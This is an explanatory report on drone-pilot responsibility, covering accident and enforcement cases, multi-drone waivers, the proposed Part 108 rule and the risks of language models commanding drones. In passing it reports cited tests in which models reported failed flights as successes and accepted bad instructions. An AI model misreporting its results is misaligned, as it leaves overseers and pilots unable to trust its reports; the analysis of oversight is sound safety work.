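The app could not have warned the pilot. The previous month, DJI had found a fault that stopped some authorised users from unlocking restricted areas, and had responded by switching off the app's information on temporary restrictions without telling users. It restored the function in October. Even with the function on, the pilot would have had to connect his tablet to the internet beforehand, because the tablet had no mobile data.

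The pilot's reliance on software was easier to excuse than most, because a safety feature had disappeared without notice, but this made little difference to the finding. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to see and avoid the helicopter because he had intentionally flown beyond visual line of sight. His incomplete knowledge of the rules and of safe practice contributed. The board noted that the app was only advisory and that relying on it alone was not enough.

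The drone was also flying itself when it collided with the helicopter. About a minute earlier, the pilot had pressed the return-to-home button, and the drone had turned round and headed towards him. The investigators found that it worked as it should. The automatic return could not detect the helicopter, and the pilot, the only person who might have prevented the collision, was looking at a map.

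The NTSB does not decide legal fault, so its finding was not a punishment, but the finding does show how investigators may treat a pilot who asks a language model whether the airspace is clear. A model can give a confident answer from old information, and its supplier can remove a data source or replace the model overnight, much as DJI switched off its warnings. The pilot should check the FAA's current notices directly.

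A drone that a model commands could also collide with another aircraft, as the Phantom did on its way home. The model may choose a reasonable route for the job but lack information about an aircraft that has just arrived. If the pilot is reading the model's messages instead of watching the sky, the board's explanation of the Staten Island collision would also apply to that flight.

### DiCiurcio's flights over Philadelphia

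Michael DiCiurcio ran a YouTube channel called PhillyDroneLife. According to the National Law Review, the FAA sent him a warning letter in October 2019 and counselled him the next month. He kept flying, and the agency then proposed a penalty of about $182,000 for flights between December 2019 and August 2020.

The penalty comes to about $7,000 a flight. Rupprecht Law, which obtained the penalty letter, counted at least 26 flights, with several alleged violations on each. Much of the evidence was public, because DiCiurcio's own videos showed the control screen with the drone's altitude, its distance from him and its position on a map.

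The government sued a Philadelphia drone pilot in February 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Lawsuit Against Philadelphia Resident, Alleging Violations of FAA Regulations* lists night flights close to tall buildings, a near miss with a church steeple, and flights over people and cars. On at least one flight, according to the complaint, he lost control of the drone and it flew on its own over the city. The government included this in its case against him, although it is the closest the complaint comes to describing a machine acting on its own.

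A court ordered DiCiurcio to stop flying while the case continued, and later held him in contempt for breaking the order. He had to surrender his drones. In January 2025 he settled, admitting all the alleged conduct and agreeing never again to operate a small drone "in any manner" in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Consent Judgment Entered Against Philadelphia Drone Flyer For Violations of FAA Regulations*. He also had to take down the channel. DroneDJ (2025) reported that the settlement spared him the $182,000, but Delaware Valley News' *Philadelphia Area Reckless Drone Pilot Gets In Serious Trouble By The FAA* (2025) said he could still owe it if he flew again.

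The words "in any manner" would almost certainly cover asking a language model to fly a drone for him, because otherwise anyone under such a ban could avoid it by typing instructions to a model.

DiCiurcio, who ignored repeated warnings, isn't much like a careful pilot with an unreliable model, but automation makes it easy to repeat a mistake. Suppose the warehouse firm orders weekly inspections for six months, using the same prompt and the same badly drawn geofence, and the drone passes over the neighbour in the garden each time. If each of the 26 flights breaks three rules, a certificated pilot could face penalties of up to $146,250, even at $1,875 a violation.

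The excuse also gets weaker with each overflight. The pilot may honestly say the first was a surprise, but by the third, the pilot knows what the model does with that prompt and has chosen to use it again.

### Akemann and the firefighting aircraft

On 9 January 2025, while the Palisades Fire was burning in Los Angeles, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage. His lawyer later said he wanted to see whether a friend's house had survived. The FAA had banned drones from the area. Akemann flew the drone at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of the aircraft. It then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aeroplane on loan from Quebec with two people on board, and tore a hole about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing.

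Akemann agreed to plead guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), an FBI official warned that ignorance of a drone pilot's duties would not protect anyone from criminal charges.

Akemann's lawyers partly blamed the software. In a statement quoted by NBC Los Angeles, they accepted responsibility on his behalf but said that mitigating factors would come to light, including his reliance on the drone's geofencing feature and "the failure of that feature". They were asking for a lighter sentence, and because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether a failed geofence could be a defence.

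The judge sentenced Akemann to 14 days in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, which covered the repairs and the rent Los Angeles County paid while the plane was out of service. Prosecutors had asked for 30 days in prison and the defence for none. According to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025), the judge stressed that the drone could have brought the plane down and that others needed to be deterred. The article does not indicate that the geofence shortened his sentence.

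The argument was weak. A working geofence might have stopped the drone, but its failure didn't make Akemann fly towards a wildfire or keep going after he lost sight of the aircraft. The same argument would be weak for the warehouse pilot if they let the model fly the drone behind the building and trusted the tool server's geofence to keep it away from the neighbour.

Pilots can no longer rely on DJI's geofencing, which blocked flights in restricted places. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that the company has removed the feature. DJI told Hunterbrook that it had introduced geofencing voluntarily in 2013, when small mass-produced drones were new and regulators needed time.

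### When reliance on software could help

Software did not excuse the pilot in any of these four cases. The argument came up again in Oregon in 2025, after Devin Montgomery flew a drone near a federal building in Portland despite a temporary restriction. In *Sentencing Letter*, his lawyer, Haub (2025), told the judge that Montgomery had believed the drone would not operate inside a restricted area, but conceded that the FAA's website would have shown him the restriction. Montgomery had already accepted guilt, and both sides were recommending probation and a $25 fee, so the software was again a reason for leniency.

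A pilot may have a better argument than Akemann or Montgomery if a language model commands the drone. Both men decided where to fly and complained that the software hadn't stopped them. The warehouse pilot asked for a roof inspection, but the model may have sent the drone next door against the pilot's wishes.

How much that helps depends on what the government has to prove. Section 107.19(d) requires the pilot to ensure compliance, so the model's choice does not excuse the violation. It may still help the pilot keep the certificate if the pilot was otherwise careful. Crimes usually also require a guilty state of mind. The case against Akemann depended on recklessness, which generally means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. It would be hard to prove recklessness against a pilot who had tested the model, kept the drone slow and grabbed the radio as soon as the drone turned.

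The defence would be much harder for a pilot who had seen the model confuse the two properties the week before. Published tests could also weaken it. Ramos Silva and Burke found that models sometimes report failed flights as successes, and a pilot who had read this couldn't easily claim not to have known the risk of trusting the model's reports.

Prosecutors already use software warnings against pilots. Mitchell Hughes flew a drone over baseball's All-Star Game in Atlanta in 2025 even though his control panel warned him about the restrictions. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that he pleaded guilty to knowingly violating national defence airspace and received six months' probation and a $500 fine. In a case over a flight at the Boston Marathon, the department also cited warnings that the controller had allegedly displayed.

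A language model can produce far more evidence of what the pilot knew than a control panel can. If it writes that the next waypoint lies outside the customer's property and the pilot types "continue", the pilot will struggle to deny knowing that. If it wrongly writes that the route is clear, that would help the pilot more, because it supports a claim of honest mistake. But the pilot at Staten Island was honestly mistaken too, and the board still expected him to watch the drone and use better sources.

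### What the FAA could detect

None of the FAA's published descriptions of its 2025 cases mentions a language model. Most of the cases concern flights near stadiums, emergencies or restricted airspace, though one is a licence suspension over an automated drone show in Orlando. The descriptions are only about a line long and give the drone's location, so a model could have chosen the route on one of those flights without the public, and possibly the FAA, knowing.

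The agency identifies drones in the air mainly by Remote ID, a radio signal that gives an identifier for the drone, its position, height and speed, and the location of either the control station or the take-off point. A receiver near the warehouse could show that the drone crossed the neighbour's yard and roughly where to find the pilot, but not whether a person, an ordinary flight program or a language model chose the path. Short legs with pauses of a few seconds between them might suggest a model, but a photographic survey can produce the same pattern.

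Switching off Remote ID would make things worse for the pilot. Zoldi lists flying without it among the violations that now lead to legal action. Investigators can also find a pilot without Remote ID. After the Staten Island collision, they traced the drone's owner from a serial number on a motor lodged in the helicopter. The prosecutor in Akemann's case said Akemann admitted owning the drone only after the FBI had searched his home.

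The FAA would probably need the pilot's account or the records from the host program and tool server to learn that a language model was in command. In a penalty or certificate case, the agency can use as evidence any record that its regulations require someone to keep, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 107 does not require anyone to keep prompts or a model's replies, so the FAA would have to ask for them or use its legal powers to demand them.

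A pilot who wants to blame the model has good reason to hand over these records, but they may reveal more than the pilot intends. The Staten Island pilot gave investigators his tablet's flight logs, which confirmed his account of the collision. They also showed that earlier that evening he had flown the drone above 547 feet and 1.8 miles away, though he had told investigators he knew about the 400-foot limit. A chat history could similarly expose earlier flights and the instructions the pilot gave for each one.

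## One pilot for many automated drones

On the evening of 21 December 2024, one remote pilot in command launched 500 drones beside Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, for a holiday light show by Sky Elements, a Texas company. Each drone weighed about 2.2 pounds (1 kilogram) and had its own preprogrammed path. Soon after take-off they began to collide. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

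The show's pilot was legally responsible for far more aircraft than anyone can steer, though no language model was involved. A pilot who supervises several drones flown by language models would have a milder form of the same problem.

### The errors before take-off

The crew of a light show fits the programmed paths to the site by setting a centre point and a heading, and an error in either moves the whole show. In Orlando, according to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news story on the investigators' final findings, the centre was about 5 metres off, which led the software to assign drones to the wrong paths. The heading was off by about 7 degrees, and the misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, two of the 500 drones did not receive the change.

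The crew was also short of time. At first, about five drones would not accept their launch data, and all 500 were on the network only about five minutes before the show, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The crew then restarted the whole fleet. All systems showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. But the file containing the final flight paths had never been sent. A green status evidently indicated that a drone was working, but not whether it had the right flight plan.

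The geofence was also wrong. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced its standard fence buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting. Together with the wrong heading, the larger buffer left less empty ground between the fence and the crowd.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre correctly over the launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for anyone else to verify the critical settings. A second person with a checklist could have caught the wrong centre, the wrong heading, the two drones that missed the update and the old fence setting, so the missing check seems at least as important as the pilot's mistake.

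### What the pilot could do after launch

The drones did not rise in even layers as they should have. It is unclear whether the pilot noticed this in time to act. As the drones lit up and moved to form the first picture, they changed position and height, hit one another and fell. Sky Elements later recovered about 42 of the affected drones and the police recovered one. Another five probably sank in the lake.

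After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones by eye and on his screen. Pausing the show would have taken several steps and left him to recover hundreds of drones from the middle of their routes. He decided it was safer to let the show finish, and the rest landed without further trouble. That may well have been the right decision, but his "final authority" over the flight amounted to a choice between finishing the show and stopping it, since he had no realistic way to steer a single drone away from a child.

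At an earlier show in Melbourne, in July 2023, the pilot did notice a problem soon after launching 500 drones over the harbour. He could tell by eye and from error messages that several were out of position, but the swarm still moved automatically towards the show area. Drones collided and crossed the geofence, according to the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator.

Automatic safeguards can act faster than a pilot, but they have limits too. At a show of 540 drones in Durham, England, in March 2025, one drone miscalculated its position, possibly because a worn motor was vibrating, and climbed to 196 metres. Its motors cut out as intended when it left the geofence. Britain's air accident investigators, the AAIB, found that it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the 60-metre strip the organisers had kept clear.

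The FAA suspended Sky Elements' Part 107 waiver after the Orlando accident, according to DroneDJ's *Misaligned drones, tech failures* (2025). The agency's list of 2025 cases includes a licence suspension over an Orlando drone show, very probably the same flight. The company told investigators that it had since allowed more setup time, expanded its training, and required the chief pilot or a second in command to verify the settings before launch. FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* describes the new check as two licensed pilots independently confirming the steps.

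Sky Elements is flying again, with much larger fleets. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for a site in Blue Ridge, Texas, let it fly up to 18,825 drones under one remote pilot between late September and the end of October 2026. A second certificated pilot must agree to the final show plan and sign the checklist. The company also needs one visual observer for every 500 drones, or 38 for a full fleet.

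The certificate sets fixed limits for stopping a show. The pilot must hold the show and land if five drones behave abnormally. They must land the show immediately if three drones hit the outer geofence, one catches fire, or two collide without triggering the normal automatic response. Under these limits, the Orlando pilot could not have let the show continue. Fixed limits mean that the pilot does not have to assess hundreds of flight paths in a few seconds, but landing every drone at once carries the danger that worried the Orlando pilot.

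As an exception, for some drones the company may replace the second pilot's agreement with a "Virtual Co-Pilot" process described in its own handbook. The name could refer to a person checking from elsewhere or to software. Software would need to compare the settings with the real site, because a program that only checked whether the files agreed with one another could approve a show centred on the wrong spot.

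### Waivers for docked drones

Light shows are an extreme case. The docked drone is closer to the roof inspection. It sits in a box at a factory or power station, flies a set route and returns to recharge. The pilot can be in an operations centre in another state. FAA waivers of § 107.35, the one-aircraft limit, let that pilot oversee several drones at once. Percepto, an inspection company, got permission for 30 drones per pilot in 2023. Before that, each Percepto drone needed its own pilot, according to *Percepto Receives Waiver to Operate 30 Drones Autonomously* (McNabb, 2023).

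Percepto's current permission is the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), number 107W-2025-01159. The FAA has since issued another *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) to Falcon Unmanned Systems, a *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) to Flying Lion, and a *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) to Deus X Defense.

| Company | Drones per pilot | In force | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
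| Percepto | 30 | May 2025 to December 2028 | Maximum height 200 feet; independent flight termination system on each drone |
| Falcon Unmanned Systems | 12 | September 2025 to June 2029 | Daylight only; parachutes; a marked controller for each drone within easy reach |
| Flying Lion | 4 | June 2026 to July 2029 | All drones within the 180 degrees in front of the pilot; marked controllers |
| Deus X Defense | 4 | June 2026 to January 2030 | Same 180-degree limit; parachutes for flights over people; marked controllers |

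The number of drones one pilot may fly depends heavily on the equipment and the site. Percepto's pilot controls and monitors the whole fleet through one system and doesn't fly over the general public. Falcon's pilot may fly over people and moving vehicles, but uses a separate controller for each drone and may fly fewer than half as many.

All four waivers require alerts when a drone leaves its geofence, loses its link or performs poorly. They also require the pilot to survey the site and plan the routes before the flight. Percepto's pilot must "ensure adequate simultaneous control" of the fleet so that the drones stay inside the permitted area. Nobody can control 30 drones at once in the ordinary sense, so the phrase seems to mean that the system keeps them all inside their boundaries while the pilot remains able to step in for any of them.

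None of the waivers lifts § 107.19, so the pilot must still be able to direct every drone. A pilot with working controls for 30 drones can arguably direct each one individually, even though two may need direction at the same time. The waivers rely on alerts, geofences and emergency systems to handle that problem.

The waivers usefully widen accountability by each naming a "Responsible Person" at the company, who accepts direct responsibility for the safety of the operations and must ensure that the pilots are trained and follow the waiver's conditions. The company can lose the waiver if it breaks those conditions.

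That matters when the pilot works for somebody else. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, has a waiver for up to six drones per pilot that covers its "piloting partners" as well as its own team, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. A partner's employee may have little say in how the screen is designed or how many drones are on a shift.

Letting a language model choose waypoints in flight would probably break the conditions of all four docked-drone waivers. The waivers require the pilot to plan routes with waypoints beforehand and the aircraft to follow them automatically. They allow manual flight when necessary, but it would be hard to argue that a route improvised by a model is manual flight. A model could still draft routes for a pilot to check before take-off. Before letting it do more, the firm should ask the FAA to amend the waiver.

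### How often two drones need the pilot at once

If one pilot has N drones in the air (12 or 30, for example), each drone needs the pilot's attention r times an hour, and each call takes t minutes, then calls take up a fraction N × r × t ÷ 60 of the pilot's time. This fraction is also roughly the chance that the pilot is already busy when another drone needs help.

The table assumes one call to the pilot per drone per hour, each lasting a minute. These figures are invented but modest. During a call, the pilot might check a strange reading, look at a person near the landing area or decide whether the wind is too strong. The table also assumes that calls are random and independent, that the pilot finishes each one before starting the next, and that one in a hundred is urgent. The last column assumes that every drone flies for eight hours a day.

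| Drones in the air | Pilot busy | Average wait if busy | Urgent calls that find the pilot busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% of the time | 32 seconds | One every 47 days |
| 6 | 10% | 33 seconds | One every 21 days |
| 12 | 20% | 38 seconds | One every 5 days |
| 30 | 50% | 60 seconds | About one a day |

An urgent call that arrives while the pilot is handling another waits about half a minute on average, even in a small fleet, and the wait changes little between 4 and 12 drones. The number of delayed urgent calls rises with the square of the number of drones, because a larger fleet produces more urgent calls and each is more likely to arrive while the pilot is busy. Going from 4 drones to 30 multiplies the fleet by 7.5 and the delayed urgent calls by about 56.

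Whether half a minute is too long depends on the hazard. If a receiver picks up a helicopter 2 kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres per second, the pilot has 40 seconds before it arrives. A 32-second wait leaves 8 seconds to understand the problem and send a command, while a 60-second wait is too long. At the warehouse, the drone could reach the yard in two seconds, so a pilot busy with another drone could not stop it in time, even with only two drones in the air.

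A good alarm would make the pilot drop the routine call. This helps a great deal, but the pilot still has to find the right drone on the screen and work out what it is doing. If that takes five seconds, a drone flying at 5 metres per second travels another 25 metres.

The table is also too optimistic because problems often affect several drones together. A storm, a network failure or a helicopter crossing the site could make every drone need attention at once. If a pilot with 12 separate controllers needs five seconds for each drone, the last one waits 55 seconds, compared with 15 seconds if there are four drones. A single button that sends the whole fleet home removes this queue, as long as all the return routes are safe. On the other hand, docked drones spend much of the day charging, so the number in the air will usually be lower than the number on the waiver.

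Language models could change the figures in either direction. A reliable model might handle routine questions and reduce the number of calls. But a pilot who has to read each of the model's commands has a much heavier load. If every drone receives a new command every 30 seconds and each takes five seconds to read, six drones fill the pilot's time. The pilot would have to skip some commands, stop watching the drones, or fly fewer of them. Drones that run on the same model may also make the same mistake at about the same time, when a single pilot is least able to deal with them all.

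Yuan and colleagues used a language model to plan a forest patrol in which a safety pilot would watch five drones. Their system sends the ground station each aircraft's position, fuel level, engine speed and oil temperature, so the pilot would have at least 20 readings to follow. The model makes the request easier to type, but the pilot would still have to monitor all five drones.

### Experiments on supervising several aircraft

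Experiments suggest that automation lets one person handle more aircraft, up to a point. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated military missions with one drone and with two. The pilots had to complete the route, search for targets and watch for system faults. Some had no automation, some had audio alerts, and some had an autopilot. Both the alerts and the autopilot improved performance by reducing competition between tasks. The autopilot also improved the search for targets, presumably because the pilots no longer had to steer.

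In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent targets while also doing other tasks. The missiles flew themselves, so the job was more like overseeing automated drones than piloting them. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse on three measures and were less aware of what was happening. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to decline seriously once a person is busy about 70% of the time.

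If that threshold carries over to docked drones, a pilot with 30 aircraft and one-minute calls would reach it at 1.4 calls per drone per hour. At two calls per drone per hour, the pilot would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing. The drone-to-pilot ratio in a waiver is therefore safe only while calls stay rare and short.

The result doesn't prove that 12 drones are safe or that 30 are too many, because redirecting a missile is different from inspecting a power station and screens have improved since 2007. A threshold for average performance is also a poor guide to emergencies. A pilot who is busy half the time is well below the 70% threshold but is still unavailable for half of the urgent calls. A company would learn more by measuring its own pilots with its own software, including on a day when several drones fail together.

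### Five tests of a nominal pilot

A nominal pilot is legally responsible for a flight but cannot in practice notice, judge and correct what the drone does. Five questions help identify a nominal pilot: can the person see the problem, understand it, act in time, override the machine, and refuse the flight? A person who lacks any of the first four abilities may be unable to prevent an accident in the air, and one who cannot refuse the flight has no safe way to avoid responsibility for it.

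The pilot must be able to notice the problem, which takes more than having the information somewhere on a screen. The Melbourne pilot was able to notice it. A pilot with 30 drones can do so if the system raises an alarm for the right one, but may not notice if a language model is flying a drone to the wrong building inside the geofence, because every reading will look normal.

The Orlando pilot would have had trouble understanding what he saw. Even if he had noticed the uneven layers at once, he could not have predicted what the drones would do next without knowing that they lacked their final paths. A pilot supervising a language model has a similar difficulty when the drone turns. The drone may be avoiding an obstacle, or the model may have confused two buildings, and both turns can look the same from the ground.

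A firm should measure the time available to the pilot in seconds and compare it with the hazard. It can test this by having someone trigger a fault without warning during a practice flight over empty ground and timing the pilot's response. It should repeat the test while the pilot is dealing with another drone, because a result with one drone is a poor guide to a shift with 12.

An override must work independently of the part that has failed and lead to a safe outcome. The Orlando pilot could in principle have paused the show, but he thought that would be more dangerous than continuing. The warehouse pilot has such an override with the radio, but not with only a chat window.

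Whether the pilot can refuse a flight is the test people most easily overlook, because the law appears to have settled it. A remote pilot in command has final authority and can decline to launch, but that may be hard when an audience is waiting or when the pilot is a contractor who expects to lose the work. In Orlando, the crew was still restarting the fleet a few minutes before the show, and Sky Elements later proposed more time on site to reduce the pressure. A company that wants its pilots to refuse unsafe flights should let them cancel without having to argue for it, and should still pay them for the shift.

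The power to refuse can make up for some weakness in the other four. A pilot who knows that nobody can stop the drones once they start moving can insist on a longer safety distance or a second check, or keep the drones on the ground. It cannot make up for all of it, because a pilot can only refuse on the basis of what they know before take-off, and in Orlando the pilot's screen was green.

### The moral crumple zone

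In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that designed it.

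In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one, and the only safety operator in the car, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for not dealing with people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

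Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged only Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had a brake pedal and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching, but Uber had chosen the software, the staffing and the monitoring.

The Orlando case only partly fits the metaphor. The pilot had almost no control when the boy was hit, but the NTSB blamed him for a setting he had got wrong on the ground, when he did have control. He was therefore not merely a scapegoat, but the company was also at fault because it had changed its fence standard less than two weeks earlier and had left one person to get everything right. The FAA responded sensibly to the company's part in the failure by suspending its waiver.

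A firm that gives one pilot 12 model-flown drones could make that pilot a clearer crumple zone. Suppose the pilot is dealing with a low battery on one drone when another turns towards the neighbour. The recording would show the pilot looking elsewhere for half a minute during the second drone's alarm. The firm's spreadsheet, with 12 drones listed next to one name, would be better evidence of why this happened than the recording, which could easily be taken to show inattention.

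### Why keep one responsible person

Keeping one responsible pilot still has good reasons behind it. If several people share the duty to stop a dangerous flight, each may assume that another is dealing with it. A single pilot in command knows the decision is theirs, and everyone else knows whom to tell about a problem. After an accident, investigators and the injured person can start with the pilot instead of waiting while a drone company, a software firm and an AI laboratory blame one another.

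Personal responsibility also encourages care before the flight. A pilot who could lose their certificate has a reason to check the centre point again, ask for a slower speed or refuse to supervise 12 drones at once. If pilots could escape all blame by pointing to the software, some would stop checking. Elish's metaphor of the "moral crumple zone" doesn't refute this, since the prospect of blame can make a pilot more careful beforehand even if the blame after an accident is unfair.

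But this incentive works only for things the pilot can influence. Threatening the pilot's certificate won't help them read two alarms at once or make a chat window respond faster. The threat may even do harm if the firm starts to treat the pilot's signature as a substitute for a better alarm or a second employee. The firm chooses how many drones to put on a shift and gains from each pilot it doesn't have to hire, so it should be accountable for the calls that arrive while the pilot is busy.

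The Responsible Person in the FAA's waivers is a reasonable model for this. The pilot still decides whether to launch and when to stop, while someone at the company is accountable for the training, the equipment and the conditions of the operation. For the roof inspections, that person should have to show how the company chose its ratio of drones to pilots, using response times measured during a busy shift. If the company can't produce those figures, it should go back to one drone per pilot until it can.

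## The proposed American rule for flights beyond visual line of sight

Under the FAA's current waivers, a company's Responsible Person shares accountability with a certificated remote pilot. On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight that would eliminate the pilot's role. The company operating the drones would be accountable for them, and none of its staff would need a pilot's certificate.

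Part 108 is not yet law. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews federal regulations has had the final rule since 10 July 2026. By statute, the FAA must issue the rule by 7 December 2026, but it had not done so when Ryan's article appeared on 3 December. The FAA may miss this deadline, since it published the proposal about eleven months late. According to Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, the president had ordered a final rule within 240 days of 5 June 2025. In January 2026, as that period was ending, the FAA reopened public comments on part of the proposal instead of issuing the rule.

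The final text could differ a good deal from the proposal, as it did with Part 107, whose first draft had no remote pilot in command.

### The company, the supervisor and the coordinator

The FAA calls its approach a "corporate responsibility model". DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the agency as reasoning that systems rather than humans will control these drones, so some duties should move from individuals to organisations. The company, as operator, would have to make sure its staff are qualified, get FAA approval for the area where it flies, and have procedures for when it loses contact with a drone.

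Every operator except a recreational one would appoint an operations supervisor. The FAA describes this person as "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft". The wording is close to § 107.19, but the supervisor's authority could cover a fleet, while a Part 107 pilot's normally covers one drone. The company would judge whether the supervisor had enough training, experience or expertise to qualify.

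The supervisor does not fly the drones and may be away from the screen when one turns the wrong way. Final authority over the fleet can therefore only be useful for decisions made in advance, such as how many drones to put on a shift or whether to trust a new version of the software. Of the five tests of a nominal pilot, a supervisor would usually fail the one on acting in time. But a supervisor should have more power than any pilot to refuse a flight, and is nominal if the company won't let them ground the fleet.

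The flight coordinator is the role closest to the existing remote pilot in command. Coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Within the past 12 months, they would need to have completed at least five hours with the aircraft's make and model, supervised by someone qualified.

Five hours of training may be enough to learn the controls, but it is very little time to learn how a language model fails. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one inspection out of 20, and each inspection takes half an hour. A trainee who completes ten inspections in those five hours has about a 60% chance of never seeing the mistake, so the company would do better to stage some failures during training.

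When a flight would need a coordinator is less certain. DroneXL reads the proposal as leaving this to the manufacturer's operating instructions. Under that reading, if the FAA accepted a design whose instructions required no coordinator, the drone could fly with nobody watching it, which Part 107 does not allow. However, the FAA fact sheet lists the coordinator as one of two required positions for certificated operators and mentions no exception.

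The manufacturer would also state in its manual how many drones one coordinator may oversee, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a drone training company. The FAA would assess, case by case, proposals to fly several drones at once. A manufacturer can measure how often its drone needs help during testing, but it can't know how busy every site will be. A coordinator with 12 drones is busy 20% of the time if each needs one minute of attention an hour, and 80% of the time if each needs four. The supervisor should treat the manual's figure as a maximum and set a lower one for a difficult site.

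Splitting the pilot's old job could also cause hesitation, because the coordinator sees the problem but the supervisor has final authority. The company's manual should let coordinators stop a flight without asking anyone.

### Permits and certificates

Companies could apply for a permit or a certificate. A permit would cover lower-risk flights of a single type, such as package delivery or aerial surveying, including inspections. It would last 24 months, and the company would have to apply at least 120 days ahead. A certificate would cover larger fleets, heavier or faster drones, and busier places. The FAA would examine the operation more thoroughly before issuing one.

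The main differences for inspections, as Pilot Institute and the FAA describe them, are:

| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Up to 25 drones | Often no fixed limit |
| Weight of each drone | Up to 110 pounds (50 kg) | Up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg) |
| Number of people nearby | Up to Category 3 of 5 | Higher categories possible |
| Company's safety system | No formal safety management system | Safety management system and training programme |

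A safety management system is a formal process for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the precautions work. A company using a language model would benefit from one even if it needed only a permit, because the process would give it a reason to record near misses before anyone got hurt.

Both kinds of operator would keep records of each flight's path, heights and assigned staff. They would report certain events to the FAA, including loss of control, damage above $500, and malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area. The fact sheet does not list prompts or a model's replies among the records, so the FAA could learn where the drone went and who was on duty but might still have to ask the company why the model sent it there.

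### What the manufacturer would have to prove

Under Part 107, a firm can connect a language model to a drone without anyone outside the firm examining the combination. Part 108 would make that much harder. The drone's manufacturer would have to test it against industry standards that the FAA accepts and then declare that it complies, though the drone would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer would also have to test and inspect each drone, collect flight data and keep it for at least two years, and give the FAA access to its facilities and documents.

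The FAA also wants the drone to do most of the flying. The drone would have to remain stable in normal and abnormal conditions, and the coordinator would control it through what the FAA calls "simplified user interaction". The FAA, as quoted by DroneXL, would not allow designs "that rely on manual control" through sticks, pedals or hobbyist joysticks. The coordinator could use buttons and touchscreens only for simple commands, such as a change of height, speed or heading.

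This would rule out the safety pilot's joystick as the main protection against a bad command, although it was a central safeguard in the Irvine flights. A company could argue that the proposal allows a backup joystick if the design does not "rely" on it, but the limit on what buttons may do suggests that the FAA wants little manual flying. An independent "land" or "return" button would fit the proposal much better, and may be safer than steering by video when the drone is several miles away.

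A chat window probably would not be acceptable, except perhaps for fixed commands such as "land now". Nothing in the FAA's description suggests that the agency had in mind commands a model must interpret.

### Whether a language model could meet the design rules

FAA (2025) describes the proposed regulations as performance-based, meaning they focus on what the drone must achieve. They could in principle allow a language model, but a general-purpose model would have trouble qualifying as the drone's whole flight control system.

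Manufacturers would keep configuration records, which identify the parts and software versions in each drone. The product has to stay the same, but if a supplier replaces the language model, the drone may no longer match the one the manufacturer tested. Running a fixed version of the model on the manufacturer's own hardware would solve this, but could make the drone much slower to respond, as the laptop tests by Ramos Silva and Burke showed.

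A manufacturer that wanted to show, with 95% confidence, that its model sends a dangerous command on fewer than one flight in 10,000 would need about 30,000 test flights without a dangerous command. Simulation makes that many flights possible, but the results are useful only if the simulated sites, weather and instructions resemble the real ones. The industry standards would have to specify how much evidence is enough, and the amount should differ between a drone flying over empty fields and one flying over houses.

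The drone would also have to detect and avoid other aircraft automatically. A language model that pauses for seconds between commands is poorly suited to this, so faster software should do it. The FAA would require manufacturers to protect drones from deliberate electronic interference, and operators to protect their networks and data. If a language model flies the drone, these protections should also cover whatever the model reads.

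A manufacturer would have a better chance if other software could refuse the model's requests. In the Irvine tests, the fixed limits on height, speed and location always held, even when the model accepted a bad instruction. The manufacturer could test such limits without predicting everything the model might write.

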